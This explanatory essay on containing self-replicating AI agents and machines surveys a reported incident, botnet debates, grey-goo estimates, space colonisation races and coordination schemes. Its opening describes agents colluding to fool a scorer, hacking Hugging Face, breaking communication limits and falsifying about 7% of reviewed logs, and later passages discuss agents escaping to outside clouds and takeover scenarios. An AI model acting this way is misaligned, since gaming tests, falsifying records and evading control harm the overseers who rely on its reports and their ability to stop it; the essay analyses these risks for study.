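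But the agents in this incident were unusually easy to recruit. OpenAI had launched all of them, and many had similar impossible tasks and a shared interest in fooling the scorer. Agents that work for rival owners on unrelated jobs would have less reason to help one another. The agents in the incident also broke limits on communication and hacking, not copying. To join an unrestrained lineage, agents would have to start making copies or give others the resources to do so.

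The group didn't sustain itself, either. Many runs ended early on 12 July, including those of the attack's main coordinators, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents' access the next day. But the message board outlasted individual agents. The agent that founded it passed its research to a newcomer with the same task, which took over as the board's organiser and coordinated hundreds of others. As with the notes in Anthropic's tests, later agents could build on earlier work without being copies of the agents that had done it.

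In the same incident, agents inserted false entries about their own actions into about 7% of the records that METR evaluated. METR saw only small-scale tests of this but couldn't rule out that it had missed others. If the restrained majority relies on activity logs to identify defectors, it has to keep those logs where agents can't alter them.

METR's account has limitations. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable, and couldn't question the main model involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR stated that the report notes every redaction important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so it provides little evidence about how easily another developer could have stopped the attack.

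### The dispute over a persistent botnet

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the Hugging Face attack in a September 2026 essay that urged the industry to slow down. *The agents that could take over the internet — or not* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" within six to twelve months. Amodei thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

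Some security specialists found the danger plausible. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, said that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti argued that thousands of agents could cause serious disruption even if their decisions were merely good enough. Attackers are already using AI to build worms, and researchers at Calif used models to help make one that could hijack WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking.

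Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), he suggests that an agent could become hard to switch off by moving to a cloud provider outside its developer's control. It might pay for the service itself or use someone else's account unnoticed, and then find money or more hardware to spread.

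Other experts doubted that a takeover was feasible. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that the internet is made up of so many different networks and technologies that controlling all of it would be nearly impossible and very expensive. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, objected that such predictions leave out the steps between the idea and its execution. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, said that AI agents need models and compute, while an ordinary botnet runs on hijacked devices at little expense. Companies that sell access to models can monitor attackers and cut them off. Attackers who use open models avoid this but have to pay for compute.

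Two other critics questioned whether the Hugging Face attack was good evidence. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told ABC News that the agents had done what OpenAI trained them to do in a test environment with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, attributed the attack to negligence rather than extraordinary ability. Sabin adds that, for the test, OpenAI had turned off the agents' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour.

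Lee's argument is strong against a botnet of household devices. Attackers who steal the devices don't pay for them, but two million of them provide only as much compute as 40 high-end chips. The argument is weaker against agents that run on stolen accounts or other companies' servers, where somebody else pays for powerful hardware. Cutting attackers off from commercial models also has limited effect if they can switch to open ones, as Anthropic's head of threat intelligence has seen malicious users do after encountering Claude's safeguards.

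The internet's varied networks protect better against permanent control than against damage. In 2024, a faulty update from a single security company grounded flights and disrupted banks and hospitals around the world, but it gave nobody control of the affected computers. Amodei's prediction combines widespread damage with lasting control, but most of the arguments for it concern damage. To keep growing, a defector would need to keep control of machines while their owners tried to recover them.

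Misra and Guerrero-Saade may well be right that better security would have prevented the attack. That is only partly reassuring, because every developer would have to avoid such lapses. But one lapse would not by itself produce the botnet that Amodei described. Reuters described Anthropic's October post as apparently the first attempt to explain how such a botnet might arise. The replicator in that post would take days to double and have very little computing power unless it could also break into data centres.

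## Estimates for replicating machines on Earth and in space

A software lineage that had run out of computers would become a physical replicator if it could operate mines, chip factories and power plants. Its growth would then depend on energy and raw materials instead of badly guarded servers. Nobody has built such a machine, but any design would have to give off heat and travel slower than light, so researchers have estimated how fast one could spread and how long others would have to stop it. According to these estimates, defenders would have a much better chance on Earth than between the stars.

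### Waste heat as a speed limit

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler warned that microscopic machines able to copy themselves out of living matter could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This became known as the "grey goo" problem. Freitas, a scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first systematic attempt to quantify it in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He began with the smallest machine he thought could consume the biosphere this way. It would have about 70 million atoms and need about 100 seconds to build a copy, while the fastest bacteria need at least 15 minutes. He estimated that all living matter weighs 5 trillion tonnes and contains enough carbon for about 1.2 trillion tonnes of machines. A population starting from one replicator would reach that mass after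 109 doublings, or about three hours.

Dispersal and a shortage of sulphur would slow replicators down. Wind would take about a month to carry them around the world from one place, but only 40 minutes if somebody released them at a million places. Existing designs contain up to 8% sulphur, while the human body contains about 0.2%, so a replicator might take 41 times as long to gather enough material for a copy. A determined designer could probably reduce both delays.

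Heat is harder to avoid. Let T be the Earth's average surface temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and let E be the heat in joules that the replicators release in their last doubling, when they convert the second half of the biosphere. The shortest time that doubling can take, in seconds, is

t = E / (2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

The first term in the denominator is the power the Earth radiates into space at temperature T, and the second is the power it receives from the sun. Their difference is the power the replicators can release without heating the planet further. At 4°C of warming, it is about 10¹⁶ watts, about 500 times humanity's present energy use. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machinery releases 100 megajoules, about five times as much as burning a kilogram of wood. E is then about 5 × 10²³ joules, and the last doubling takes 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 19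 months.

| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ per kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C (4°C of warming in this model) | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47°C | 46 days | 1 hour |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas concluded that replicators that warmed the planet by 4°C, roughly the amount he thought climate scientists would notice at once, would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. His formula suggests a longer time, because heat also limits the earlier doublings, which together take about as long as the last one.

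The right-hand column is much less reassuring. Drexler argued that chemistry that wastes almost no energy could in theory reduce the heat to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, and the last doubling could then take 17 minutes without boiling the oceans. Freitas replied that nobody had a design that came close, and that plants still use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon. Freitas's conclusion therefore depends on a judgement about future engineering as well as on physics.

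The early doublings would be fast even if the last ones were slow. In one of Freitas's examples, replicators that can copy themselves every 100 seconds limit their growth to keep the planet at or below 27°C. Heat doesn't slow them until they weigh 50 million tonnes in total, which they could reach within three hours. Their last 17 doublings then take about seven months. When this slower phase begins, 99.999% of the living world is still intact, but the defenders already have 50 million tonnes to remove.

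A replicator could try to escape notice by growing slowly. Freitas calculated that it would then need many years, during which plants would grow back. To outpace this regrowth, it would have to consume at least 0.4% of all living matter a year, and perhaps as much as 10%. People could also find it by sampling soil, water and air.

Computers have a similar heat signature. A million AI chips drawing 700 watts each give off 700 megawatts of heat, about as much power as a mid-sized power station generates, so a lineage that builds its own data centres cannot easily hide them. The same lineage would be much harder to detect if it ran on millions of household devices that already give off heat.

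### Less warning from the air

Freitas also considered replicators that would multiply elsewhere before attacking the biosphere, such as on the seabed, where they could feed on methane. He estimated that those on the seabed would measurably warm the water once they weighed 20,000 tonnes in total, after using less than a billionth of the ocean's non-living carbon.

Airborne replicators would leave much less time. These specks of dust would run on sunlight, take carbon from the air and copy themselves about every 46 minutes. Starting from one speck, they would block 1% of the sunlight after 1.85 days and nearly all of it after two days. Instruments could notice a 1% change in sunlight, so people would have about three and a half hours of warning. Freitas thought better dust monitors might detect a hundred-millionth of the final amount. By his growth formula, that would extend the warning to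 about 14 hours.

He proposed a defensive fleet of microscopic flying robots carrying fine nets. The fleet would weigh 88,000 tonnes, take off from a million sites and filter the whole atmosphere in about a day. With only a few hours of warning, it could not finish before the dust darkened the sky. But the dust needs sunlight, so its own shade would end its exponential growth, and it would take another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. The defenders could catch up in that time if they had built the fleet beforehand.

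### Defences that exist before the attack

Drexler's 1986 warning about replicators came with a proposal for "active shields", automated defences that would search for and destroy dangerous machines. In chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*, he wanted to explore what was physically possible thoroughly enough to defend against every threat that could exist. Replicators and AI systems would help build the shields, adding to defenders' traditional advantages.

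Freitas described some of those advantages. Defenders can build a large stock of machines in advance and use all of them to attack, while replicators have to copy themselves and avoid destruction at the same time. It also usually takes less effort to wreck a complicated machine than to build one. He estimated the force needed to stop a population from growing:

defenders' mass = replicators' mass × (time to destroy one / time to copy one)

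If a defending robot needs 10 seconds to find and disable a machine that copies itself every 100 seconds, defenders with a tenth of the replicators' total mass can keep the replicator population steady. As in the growth models with enforcement, removals have to keep pace with copying. But replicators take longer to find as they become rare, so removing the last few could be much harder than holding back millions.

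An attacker could also design machines that multiply quietly, then all stop copying and start destroying. Freitas thought that only defences prepared in advance would be fully effective at that point. Defenders would therefore have to search constantly for machines that were still multiplying. He calculated, for example, that robots with a total volume of 1,000 cubic metres could inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year, using 10 gigawatts. In the near term, he proposed infrared satellites to look for unexplained hot spots, a long research programme on countermeasures, and an immediate moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves without supervision. Computer simulations of such machines would remain legal because defenders need them.

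Supporters of active defences disagree about whether the defending machines must also copy themselves. Freitas preferred defenders that couldn't replicate. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* argues that a defence without self-replication would eventually fail against increasingly sophisticated attackers. According to *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil also thought that defence would require self-replicating machines, and suspected that nanotechnologists had moved away from them largely for political reasons. The computer scientist Bill Joy objected that a self-replicating defence would itself be dangerous.

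The dispute is whether a restrained majority can defend its limit without breaking it. Writing about manufacturing in general, Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in 2004 that a factory could make products in enormous quantities, including parts for more factories, without containing any machine that can sustain and copy itself in the wild. The factory stays in one place and depends on prepared materials that people supply. A majority with such factories could produce defenders quickly and still decide how many to make. It would have to give up a fixed cap on the number of machines, but it could keep control over copying.

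If useful work doesn't require free-living replicators, a defector is unlikely to appear as a by-product of industry. Freitas also thought that a machine able to consume the biosphere was very unlikely to arise by accident, because it would be so difficult to design. Deliberate misuse is therefore the main danger, and a ban would not stop everyone. Freitas and Merkle (2004) argued in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that attempts to block all molecular nanotechnology would fail, and would mostly slow down the responsible groups that might develop defences. The moratorium Freitas had proposed in 2000 was narrower and covered only physical machines that forage for themselves.

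All of these estimates assume that a replicator can make every part it needs. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) questions whether anyone has worked out how a spacecraft could do this. It asks for every step from raw asteroid material to finished iron machine parts without supplies from Earth, and how a probe would make electrical insulation or package its computer chips. Engineers call the parts that a replicator cannot make "vitamins". Adding the equipment to make them all might leave the first probe too heavy to launch. For a physical AI lineage on Earth, advanced chips would be the most obvious vitamin. As long as the lineage has to buy them, the majority can stop its growth by refusing to sell, and doesn't need to find any of the copies to do so.

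### The race for unowned stars

Probes that built more probes at every star they reached would soon be too far away to police. Hanson's 1998 model describes what happens if they spread without restriction. Colonists travel as "seeds" between "oases" such as stars. A seed that lands safely builds up an economy and later launches seeds of its own. The first to land keeps the oasis, because Hanson assumed that nobody could enforce a claim to an empty star against colonists travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonists start with varied values or develop them over time, and each colony makes its own decisions. They all have equally good technology, which has stopped improving, and the race lasts long enough for small differences in speed to add up.

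If a colony launches N seeds, and colonists have to launch A seeds for one to survive the journey, the number of seeds that arrive safely is

G = N / A

Suppose each colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 100 survives, so G is 10. Some descendants could give up this growth to spread faster. They might launch sooner, when they can build only 100 seeds, or fly so fast that only one seed in 1,000 survives. Either way, they would still replace themselves and would pull ahead of everyone else. Lineages at the frontier keep making this trade until G falls to 1. Hanson's first result is therefore that, on average, only one seed from each frontier colony survives to found another, however many the colony launches.

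How fast a lineage spreads between stars depends on its average speed, including stops. A seed that covers 10 light-years at half the speed of light spends 20 years in flight. If its colony then spends 20 years preparing the next launch, the lineage advances at a quarter of the speed of light. With only five years of preparation, it advances at 0.4 times the speed of light. A colony that delays its next launch for any other purpose, such as making art or keeping its population small, falls behind colonies that don't.

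Colonists would also devote enormous resources to making seeds tougher. If only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the risk per light-year raises the chance to one in a million. With the same total resources, a colony could therefore use up to a million times as much on each seed and still expect at least as many to survive.

Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind use whatever helps them catch up and ignore resources that take too long to develop. Slower settlers could follow and use what remains. If they advanced at 79% of the frontier's speed from the same starting point, they would reach about half the volume the frontier does, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

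Hanson's later essay, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, gave at least a 5% chance that these assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. Hanson also argued that enforcement could still work while the economy around the Earth is growing and improving its technology quickly, because it could send later, better ships after anyone who left without permission. For example, a ship travelling at 90% of the speed of light with a one-year head start would be caught by a pursuer travelling at 99% 11 years after leaving, just under 10 light-years from home. Once everyone's ships are equally fast, a pursuer can catch up only when the fugitive stops, and by then the fugitive may have launched seeds in many directions.

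### Shulman's reply

Carl Shulman answered Hanson's argument in 2012 on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium. He imagined two civilisations starting to colonise an empty universe at about the same time from nearby places. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the "Locusts" want only to expand as fast as possible. Hanson's argument suggests that the Locusts would take nearly everything, but Shulman thought the two would be almost equally competitive. The Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed until they have reached the most distant galaxies available, and only then use their resources for happy lives.

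The Eudaimonians have to carry instructions for what to do later, which add a little weight. A probe already needs an AI system and vast amounts of technical data, so Shulman guessed that the instructions might increase its storage by one part in a billion. Because storage is only a small part of a probe, which also needs engines, fuel and manufacturing equipment, he suggested that they might slow travel by only one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind the Locusts and arrive less than four days after them. The spacing of stars, collisions with meteorites and other accidents would make far more difference.

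These numbers are illustrative rather than measured, but they leave a lot of room for error. A penalty a thousand times as large would still put the Eudaimonians only 10 light-years behind. Chance matters more if both groups start from exactly the same place, because the slower group would get nothing if it arrived even four days late at every star, so it needs luck to reach some stars first. If the two groups start a few light-years apart, each has a head start on its own side.

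A tiny disadvantage would decide an endless race, but the expansion of the universe makes this race finite. If the civilisations started 10 light-years apart, a penalty of one part in a trillion would use up that head start after 10 trillion light-years. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them. But distant galaxies recede faster than nearby ones, and Shulman noted that only those within some billions of light-years are reachable even in principle. The race would therefore end long before so small a difference could matter.

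The end of the race also limits how much the Eudaimonians have to waste. Locusts behind the frontier might take whole solar systems apart to improve their distant relatives' chances very slightly. The Eudaimonians would do the same while it gained them more resources than it used. As the universe filled up, there would be fewer new colonies to win, so they could stop, and they would have no reason to burn the last stars they reached.

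Shulman's reply works only if the instructions survive a very long chain of copying. In living things, mutations would soon produce descendants that ignored the instructions. Computers can keep several copies of a file, compare them and repair the differences. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a probe that keeps three independent copies and follows the majority cuts that chance to about three in a trillion. More copies or better error-correcting codes reduce it further. *To evolve or not to evolve* proposes the same protection for a self-replicating machine that would build infrastructure on the Moon, with two kill switches in case error correction fails to stop it evolving.

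Error correction preserves the file but can't guarantee that the probe will still follow it. A probe intelligent enough to run a colony might learn, reinterpret its instructions or deliberately write new ones for its successors. Error correction would protect the Locusts' goals equally well.

Later work on the physics supports Shulman's view that colonists need not burn most of the resources they find. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considered probes that fly straight to distant galaxies instead of hopping between neighbouring stars. Such probes go through far fewer generations, so selection has fewer chances to favour wasteful strategies. Collisions with dust and radiation also limit how fast probes can practically travel, and burning more resources beyond that point gains little.

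Sandberg found that the richer of two groups starting from the same place should win everything if each can see what the other is doing, because it can send equally heavy probes to the same stars at higher speed. A restrained majority that owned almost everything at the start would have this advantage over a lone defector if it joined the race, but it could still lose by racing carelessly. In one example, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light-years away and arrives in 240 years, although it could have gathered resources from nearby stars first and launched faster probes. A poorer group does this and arrives in 214 years, whereas going straight there would have taken it about 360.

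### Patience and defence

In a comment on Shulman's post, Hanson accepted much of the argument, agreeing that patient colonists could end up with a large share of the remaining resources if they controlled a large fraction of the frontier at the start and competed as aggressively as everyone else. But he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. One reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. The programming problem may be easier, but somebody has to solve it before the first launch because no one can recall the probes to correct a mistake.

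Another commenter doubted that the patient colonists could keep what they had won. If attackers kept arriving, the colonists might have to use all their resources for defence and never make anyone happy. Someone replied that stars are very far apart, and that colonists who felt threatened could use their resources quickly instead of saving them for trillions of years. This would be less efficient but would still achieve part of their aim.

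Hanson was also fairly optimistic about defence in his later essay. He assumed that even a moderately developed colony could repel invaders using far fewer resources than it would take to send them across interstellar space. Colonists who stayed behind could therefore hold a star indefinitely, and a frontier lineage that left a few colonists at some of its stops would lose very little speed. As another deterrent, Sandberg suggested that defenders could destroy their own resources rather than surrender them, which would leave an invader with a net loss. Neither argument applies to an attacker who wants only to destroy, and Hanson thought that long-range weapons for that purpose might take few enough resources to be practical.

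The same commenter asked why anyone would pay for probes that make strangers happy billions of years from now. One reply was that Locusts would have even more trouble finding supporters, because an interstellar launch takes a huge effort and few people would support one just for the sake of replication. This is plausible if the project needs public support, but a defector with its own factories would not have to persuade anyone.

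### Restraint that cannot wait

During the race, Shulman's Eudaimonians make probes as fast as the Locusts do and postpone everything else. When a reader asked whether the Locusts would pull ahead by making more probes while the Eudaimonians used their resources to increase happiness, Shulman replied that the Eudaimonians would concentrate on probes and speed first and switch later. His answer works for agents whose goals can wait, but not for agents that limit their copying throughout.

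In the earlier example, seeds that travelled 10 light-years in 20 years and then stopped for five advanced at 0.4 times the speed of light. Self-limiting colonists who used the same ships but waited 85 years at each stop, until they needed another settlement, would advance at less than 0.1 times the speed of light. By the time the fast lineage had filled a given volume, the self-limiting colonists would have had time to cover only about 1.3% of it. If both started from the same place, the fast lineage would already have claimed most of the stars in that smaller region.

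*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* calls Shulman's idea "convergent preemptive colonization" and accepts that it narrows the gap between many sets of values. The strategy doesn't help people who object to expansion itself, such as those who don't want to cause "space pollution". In the comments, the author expected colonists who insist on expanding safely to lose to those who don't. Any precaution that slows the journey puts colonists at this disadvantage, because they can't postpone it until the race is over.

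A majority could avoid part of the problem by keeping control of copying at home and sending out stations that are not allowed to copy themselves. Sandberg calculated that a solar system's worth of mass could launch 5.4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of probes at each of ten billion stars, assuming perfect conversion of mass into energy. Even a trillionth of that would be 54,000 tonnes per star, so the majority could send a station to each one. It would have to accept billions of stations, decide to send them before a defector got too far ahead, and give each one enough equipment to hold its star alone.

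## Does containment require a single authority?

The restrained majority consists of many owners, companies and governments, and an unrestrained replicator can spread if only a few of them ignore it. In 2004, Bostrom concluded that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could reliably hold back agents that multiply as fast as they can. He wanted to protect minds that spend time on friendship and art, but his argument takes the same form if the slower replicators are AI agents that limit their copying.

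### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom saw two ways to stop fast copiers from prevailing. Society could prevent them from arising, or it could change conditions so that unlimited copying no longer gives them an advantage.

Bostrom called preventing dangerous changes in agents "a non-starter", except as an extra precaution. Error correction can deal with random copying errors, but agents also change as they learn, gain abilities or combine parts from other agents. Nobody can foresee all the results, and ruling out every dangerous change might require society to ban experiments and never reorganise itself. Bostrom also assumed that some people alive today would make many copies of themselves if they could, so the population already contains potential defectors.

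The remaining option is to change the incentives. Laws and institutions partly determine which types multiply, and Bostrom preferred taxes and subsidies to an outright ban because the type that multiplies faster may do useful work. To apply this to copying, a government might charge owners a fee for each agent above a limit. If an extra copy earns $50 a day and costs $40 to run, a daily fee of $15 turns a $10 profit into a $5 loss. The fee has no effect on copies that run on stolen accounts, so enforcers would still have to remove those.

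A country that adopts such a policy alone will fall behind countries that don't, which is why Bostrom thought the authority had to cover the whole world. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One limits its agents and grows by 5% a year, while the other has no limit and grows by 8%. After 50 years, the restrained country produces only about a fifth of their combined output. A government that expects this might drop its limits at once, so competition could end the policy long before any country falls behind. A singleton has no outside rivals, so it can grow more slowly without being overtaken.

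This step assumes that the limits reduce growth. Bostrom made an exception for policies that maximise a country's output, and a rule against unauthorised copying may sometimes be such a policy. If defectors steal accounts and clog networks, a country that removes them could grow faster than one that doesn't. The step is more convincing for lineages that cover their own costs, because a country that turns them away loses their work and their taxes.

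Bostrom also considered a world without a singleton that goes to war over resources. He didn't think the slower agents would necessarily lose, since they could ally with some of the faster ones. If advanced minds could prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance, slower agents on the winning side might be safe forever. But the winning alliance would then be a singleton created through war.

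### Whether the majority already qualifies

Bostrom used the word "singleton" to cover much more than world government, so the conclusion is not necessarily a case for one. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) lists two of a singleton's powers. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A world republic or a dictatorship could have these powers, and so could a superintelligent machine that the territory's inhabitants hardly notice. In 2004, Bostrom had also counted a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton.

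Even a moral code could count as a single authority. Bostrom imagined a code whose followers give preferential treatment to one another. Once enough agents follow it and can check who else does, outsiders benefit from joining. For example, if hosts with 90% of the world's compute rent only to owners who respect a copying limit, an owner who refuses the limit can use at most the remaining 10%.

A restrained majority that enforces its rule this way has some of a singleton's powers. It can suppress one kind of threat, but it doesn't set taxes or borders, and its members could still go to war over something else. If this arrangement counts as a singleton, the claim that containment requires one means little more than that enforcers must act together wherever a defector could grow. Bostrom's argument doesn't establish the far stronger claim that containment requires a world government.

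The number of countries that have to take part depends on what the replicator needs. One uncooperative country could shelter the replicator in its data centres. Once its copies had filled them, it could grow further only by buying more chips or breaking into machines abroad, and the other countries could try to prevent both.

### Copying the defector's methods

A majority might also keep its position without a central authority, by copying whatever makes the defector grow. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) formulates this idea for a contest between people and AI systems whose goals people don't share. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence whose holders can decide later what to use it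 for.

If the majority starts with 99 units of compute and the defector with 1, and both double every month, they have 101,376 and 1,024 units after ten months. The majority still holds 99%. On the assumption that both can grow equally fast, a country or company falls behind only if something prevents it from using its rivals' methods, so a single global authority, which Bostrom calls a singleton, isn't the only way to keep pace.

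The majority can't easily match a defector's growth and keep its promise to limit itself. If it runs an agent on every unit, its population has multiplied by 1,024. It could keep the limit on copies by buying chips and power plants and leaving them idle, but someone would have to pay for machines that earn nothing. A conditional promise might work better, with owners observing the limit until a defector passes a certain size and expanding after that. This could deter a company that cares about its market share, but not a program that copies itself whenever it can.

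Matching also protects the majority's share without containing the defector. After ten months, the defector in this example has 1,024 times its starting compute and could do far more damage.

Christiano accepted that the assumption can fail. People who care less about the distant future spend more of their resources now, which gives an advantage to AI systems that save everything. Christiano thought these people would lose share only once. If the majority spends a fifth of its 99 units and then invests the rest just as the defector does, its share drops from 99% to 98.8% and stays there. If it instead spends a fifth of its income every year, it grows more slowly than the defector and its share keeps shrinking. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, wasn't sure the loss would happen only once and thought even a single loss could forfeit much of the future's potential.

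People can also strengthen a defector voluntarily. Christiano was particularly worried about people who give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Similarly, a company might hire a defector's copies because they are cheap, and its payments would fund more copies.

Dai objected more broadly that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, and that an AI system that respects its users' mistakes will lose to one that has no such users. Christiano replied that users could give a broad instruction, such as to acquire flexible influence and keep them in control of it, and leave the details to AI systems that know as much about useful resources as their competitors do. Dai also suggested that the "assumption" is really a goal to work towards, and Christiano agreed that it needed a better name.

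In a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described an exception that is harder to resolve. Agents like the Locusts in Shulman's reply to Hanson might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wants the galaxy for another purpose can't copy this strategy without destroying the galaxy they wanted to use.

Carlsmith distinguishes between handicaps caused by an agent's values and the extra work of getting AI systems to pursue the intended goals at all. A limit on copying is a handicap of the first kind. Even perfectly obedient AI systems would multiply more slowly if their owners told them to stop at ten copies, so solving the technical problem of alignment wouldn't remove the disadvantage.

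### Three conditions that could stop the competition

Assadi treats a single authority as one of several ways to prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A world government could do this by banning practices that bring a competitive advantage. Several powers could do the same by agreement if they could coordinate strongly enough. And if defence were much easier than attack, communities could ignore their faster-growing rivals.

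Assuming that competition prevails if all three conditions are absent, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi gives no numbers. The ones below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| | Optimist | Middle view | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 50% | 80% | 95% |
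| No strong coordination, given that | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| No strong defensive advantage, given both | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| All three missing | 4.5% | 24% | 53% |

The later probabilities are conditional because the conditions can fail for the same reasons. For example, distrust that prevents a world government may also prevent treaties. The product is only a lower bound, since a world government could exist and still allow competition to continue. The product also covers much more than one unrestrained lineage, so it doesn't estimate the chance that a defector takes over. Assadi wanted to show how confident someone must be to dismiss the danger. A person who is 75% sure at each step that the condition will hold still faces a 1.6% risk.

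No state has ever ruled the whole world, and international bodies generally can't use force against governments that defy them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds trying to build weapons.

Agreements without a central authority have a better record. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered places and drew lots for starting places. Each fisher moved one place along every day, so nobody kept the best spot. The fishers enforced the system themselves, which was easier because anyone on the water could see a boat in the wrong place. By contrast, only the host can see an extra AI agent on a private server, and even the host may not notice it.

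Governments also have trouble proving that they will keep a promise. Assadi describes a proposal for environmental treaties in which countries deposit large sums in advance and forfeit them if they cheat. If a government had deposited $8 billion and would gain $5 billion by breaking a copying limit, cheating would lose money on average if the chance of being caught were above 62.5%.

Rivals might instead build machines together that enforce an agreement automatically, but a 2015 programming contest suggests that one side could hide a cheat in the code. Contestants had to write nuclear weapons inspection software that looked honest to expert readers but secretly cheated. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a genuine warhead, which would let a country take credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Assadi therefore doubts the common view that advanced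 AI systems will coordinate easily by showing one another their code, especially if they resemble today's models, whose workings are hard to read.

Assadi's example of strong defence is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life while farmers took over the continents. The islanders didn't have to outgrow the farmers or negotiate with them, because the farmers' ships couldn't reach them. Most computers have no such protection, although a network that accepts no outside connections comes close.

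### Many powers or one

If defence is weak, a defector might become the single authority itself. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled how this could happen between two AI systems that seek power. One starts ahead of the other by a lag L. It needs a time A to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival, and the rival needs a time D to prepare a defence. The leader ends up alone if

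A < L + D

If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the defender starts 15 days after the attacker, the defence is ready on day 18 and both systems survive. If the defender starts 60 days after the attacker, the attack comes first. The attacker has the advantage in this model because the defender starts later and has to prepare faster to be ready in time.

A restrained majority can avoid this handicap by preparing before any defector exists. If its defence takes 20 days to build and it begins 30 days before the defector does, it will be ready 10 days before the defector starts. This only works against attacks the defence was built to stop.

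Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also draw on research suggesting that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace when both sides spend little, and that defenders may gain it when both spend a lot. Suppose a system has ten flaws and an attacker finds one at random. A defender who has fixed one flaw stops the attack only 10% of the time, while a defender who has fixed nine stops it 90% of the time. A wealthy majority could therefore protect itself much better than many small owners who each do a little.

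They tentatively conclude that people would be safer with many powerful AI systems than with one. If each system has a 10% chance of sharing human values, then a single ruling system has only that 10% chance of being on humanity's side. Among many systems, about 10% will be on humanity's side, and people may be able to form coalitions with some of the others. But lasting conflict between the systems could kill people who took no part in it. The comparison also depends on each system's values being independent of the others'. If most of the systems descend from the same model, nearly all of them may share human values, or nearly all may lack them.

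Having more powers makes it more likely that one will let an unrestrained lineage loose, but it also leaves others able to respond. If ten powers each have a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 40%, and the others can then respond. With a single authority the chance might be only 5%, but nobody outside it could help if it failed.

For the very long run, Carlsmith concluded in a talk that the best futures would probably require considerable constraint on locust-like competitors, despite the dangers of such control. A commenter thought this too pessimistic and put the chance that defence dominates in space at about 80%. By that estimate, letting the locusts compete freely would lose only about a fifth of the future's expected value. Both views are personal judgements, since nobody has experience of interstellar war.

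The same commenter mentioned vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at almost the speed of light. Local defence couldn't stop it, so if an agent with few resources could trigger it, someone would have to police every place where an agent might try. Containing a replicator is less demanding, because a lineage that survives in a few neglected places does limited harm as long as enforcers keep it from growing.

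### Loyal copies for both sides

Large-scale enforcement needs many trustworthy enforcers, and AI could supply them. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, examined this possibility for software copies of human brains. Shulman expected competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members accept deletion for the sake of the group. Such a group could save a member at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete that copy afterwards.

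Owners could also keep the copies loyal by testing one saved version exhaustively, running as many copies of it as they needed, and replacing each one before experience changed its values. Shulman imagined a police force with as many as one officer for every other resident. It could enforce limits on reproduction or protect a democratic constitution, but it could also make a totalitarian government permanent.

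Two governments that distrust each other could send joint inspection teams of AI copies from both sides. The teams would work inside a program that both governments can read. They could send only short, public messages, and any member could raise the alarm independently. Regularly returning the inspectors to an earlier saved state would make them forget what they had seen, so governments could admit them without giving away military secrets. This would make it easier for each government to prove it is keeping its promises, although the nuclear software contest shows that being able to read a shared program may not be enough to make it trustworthy.

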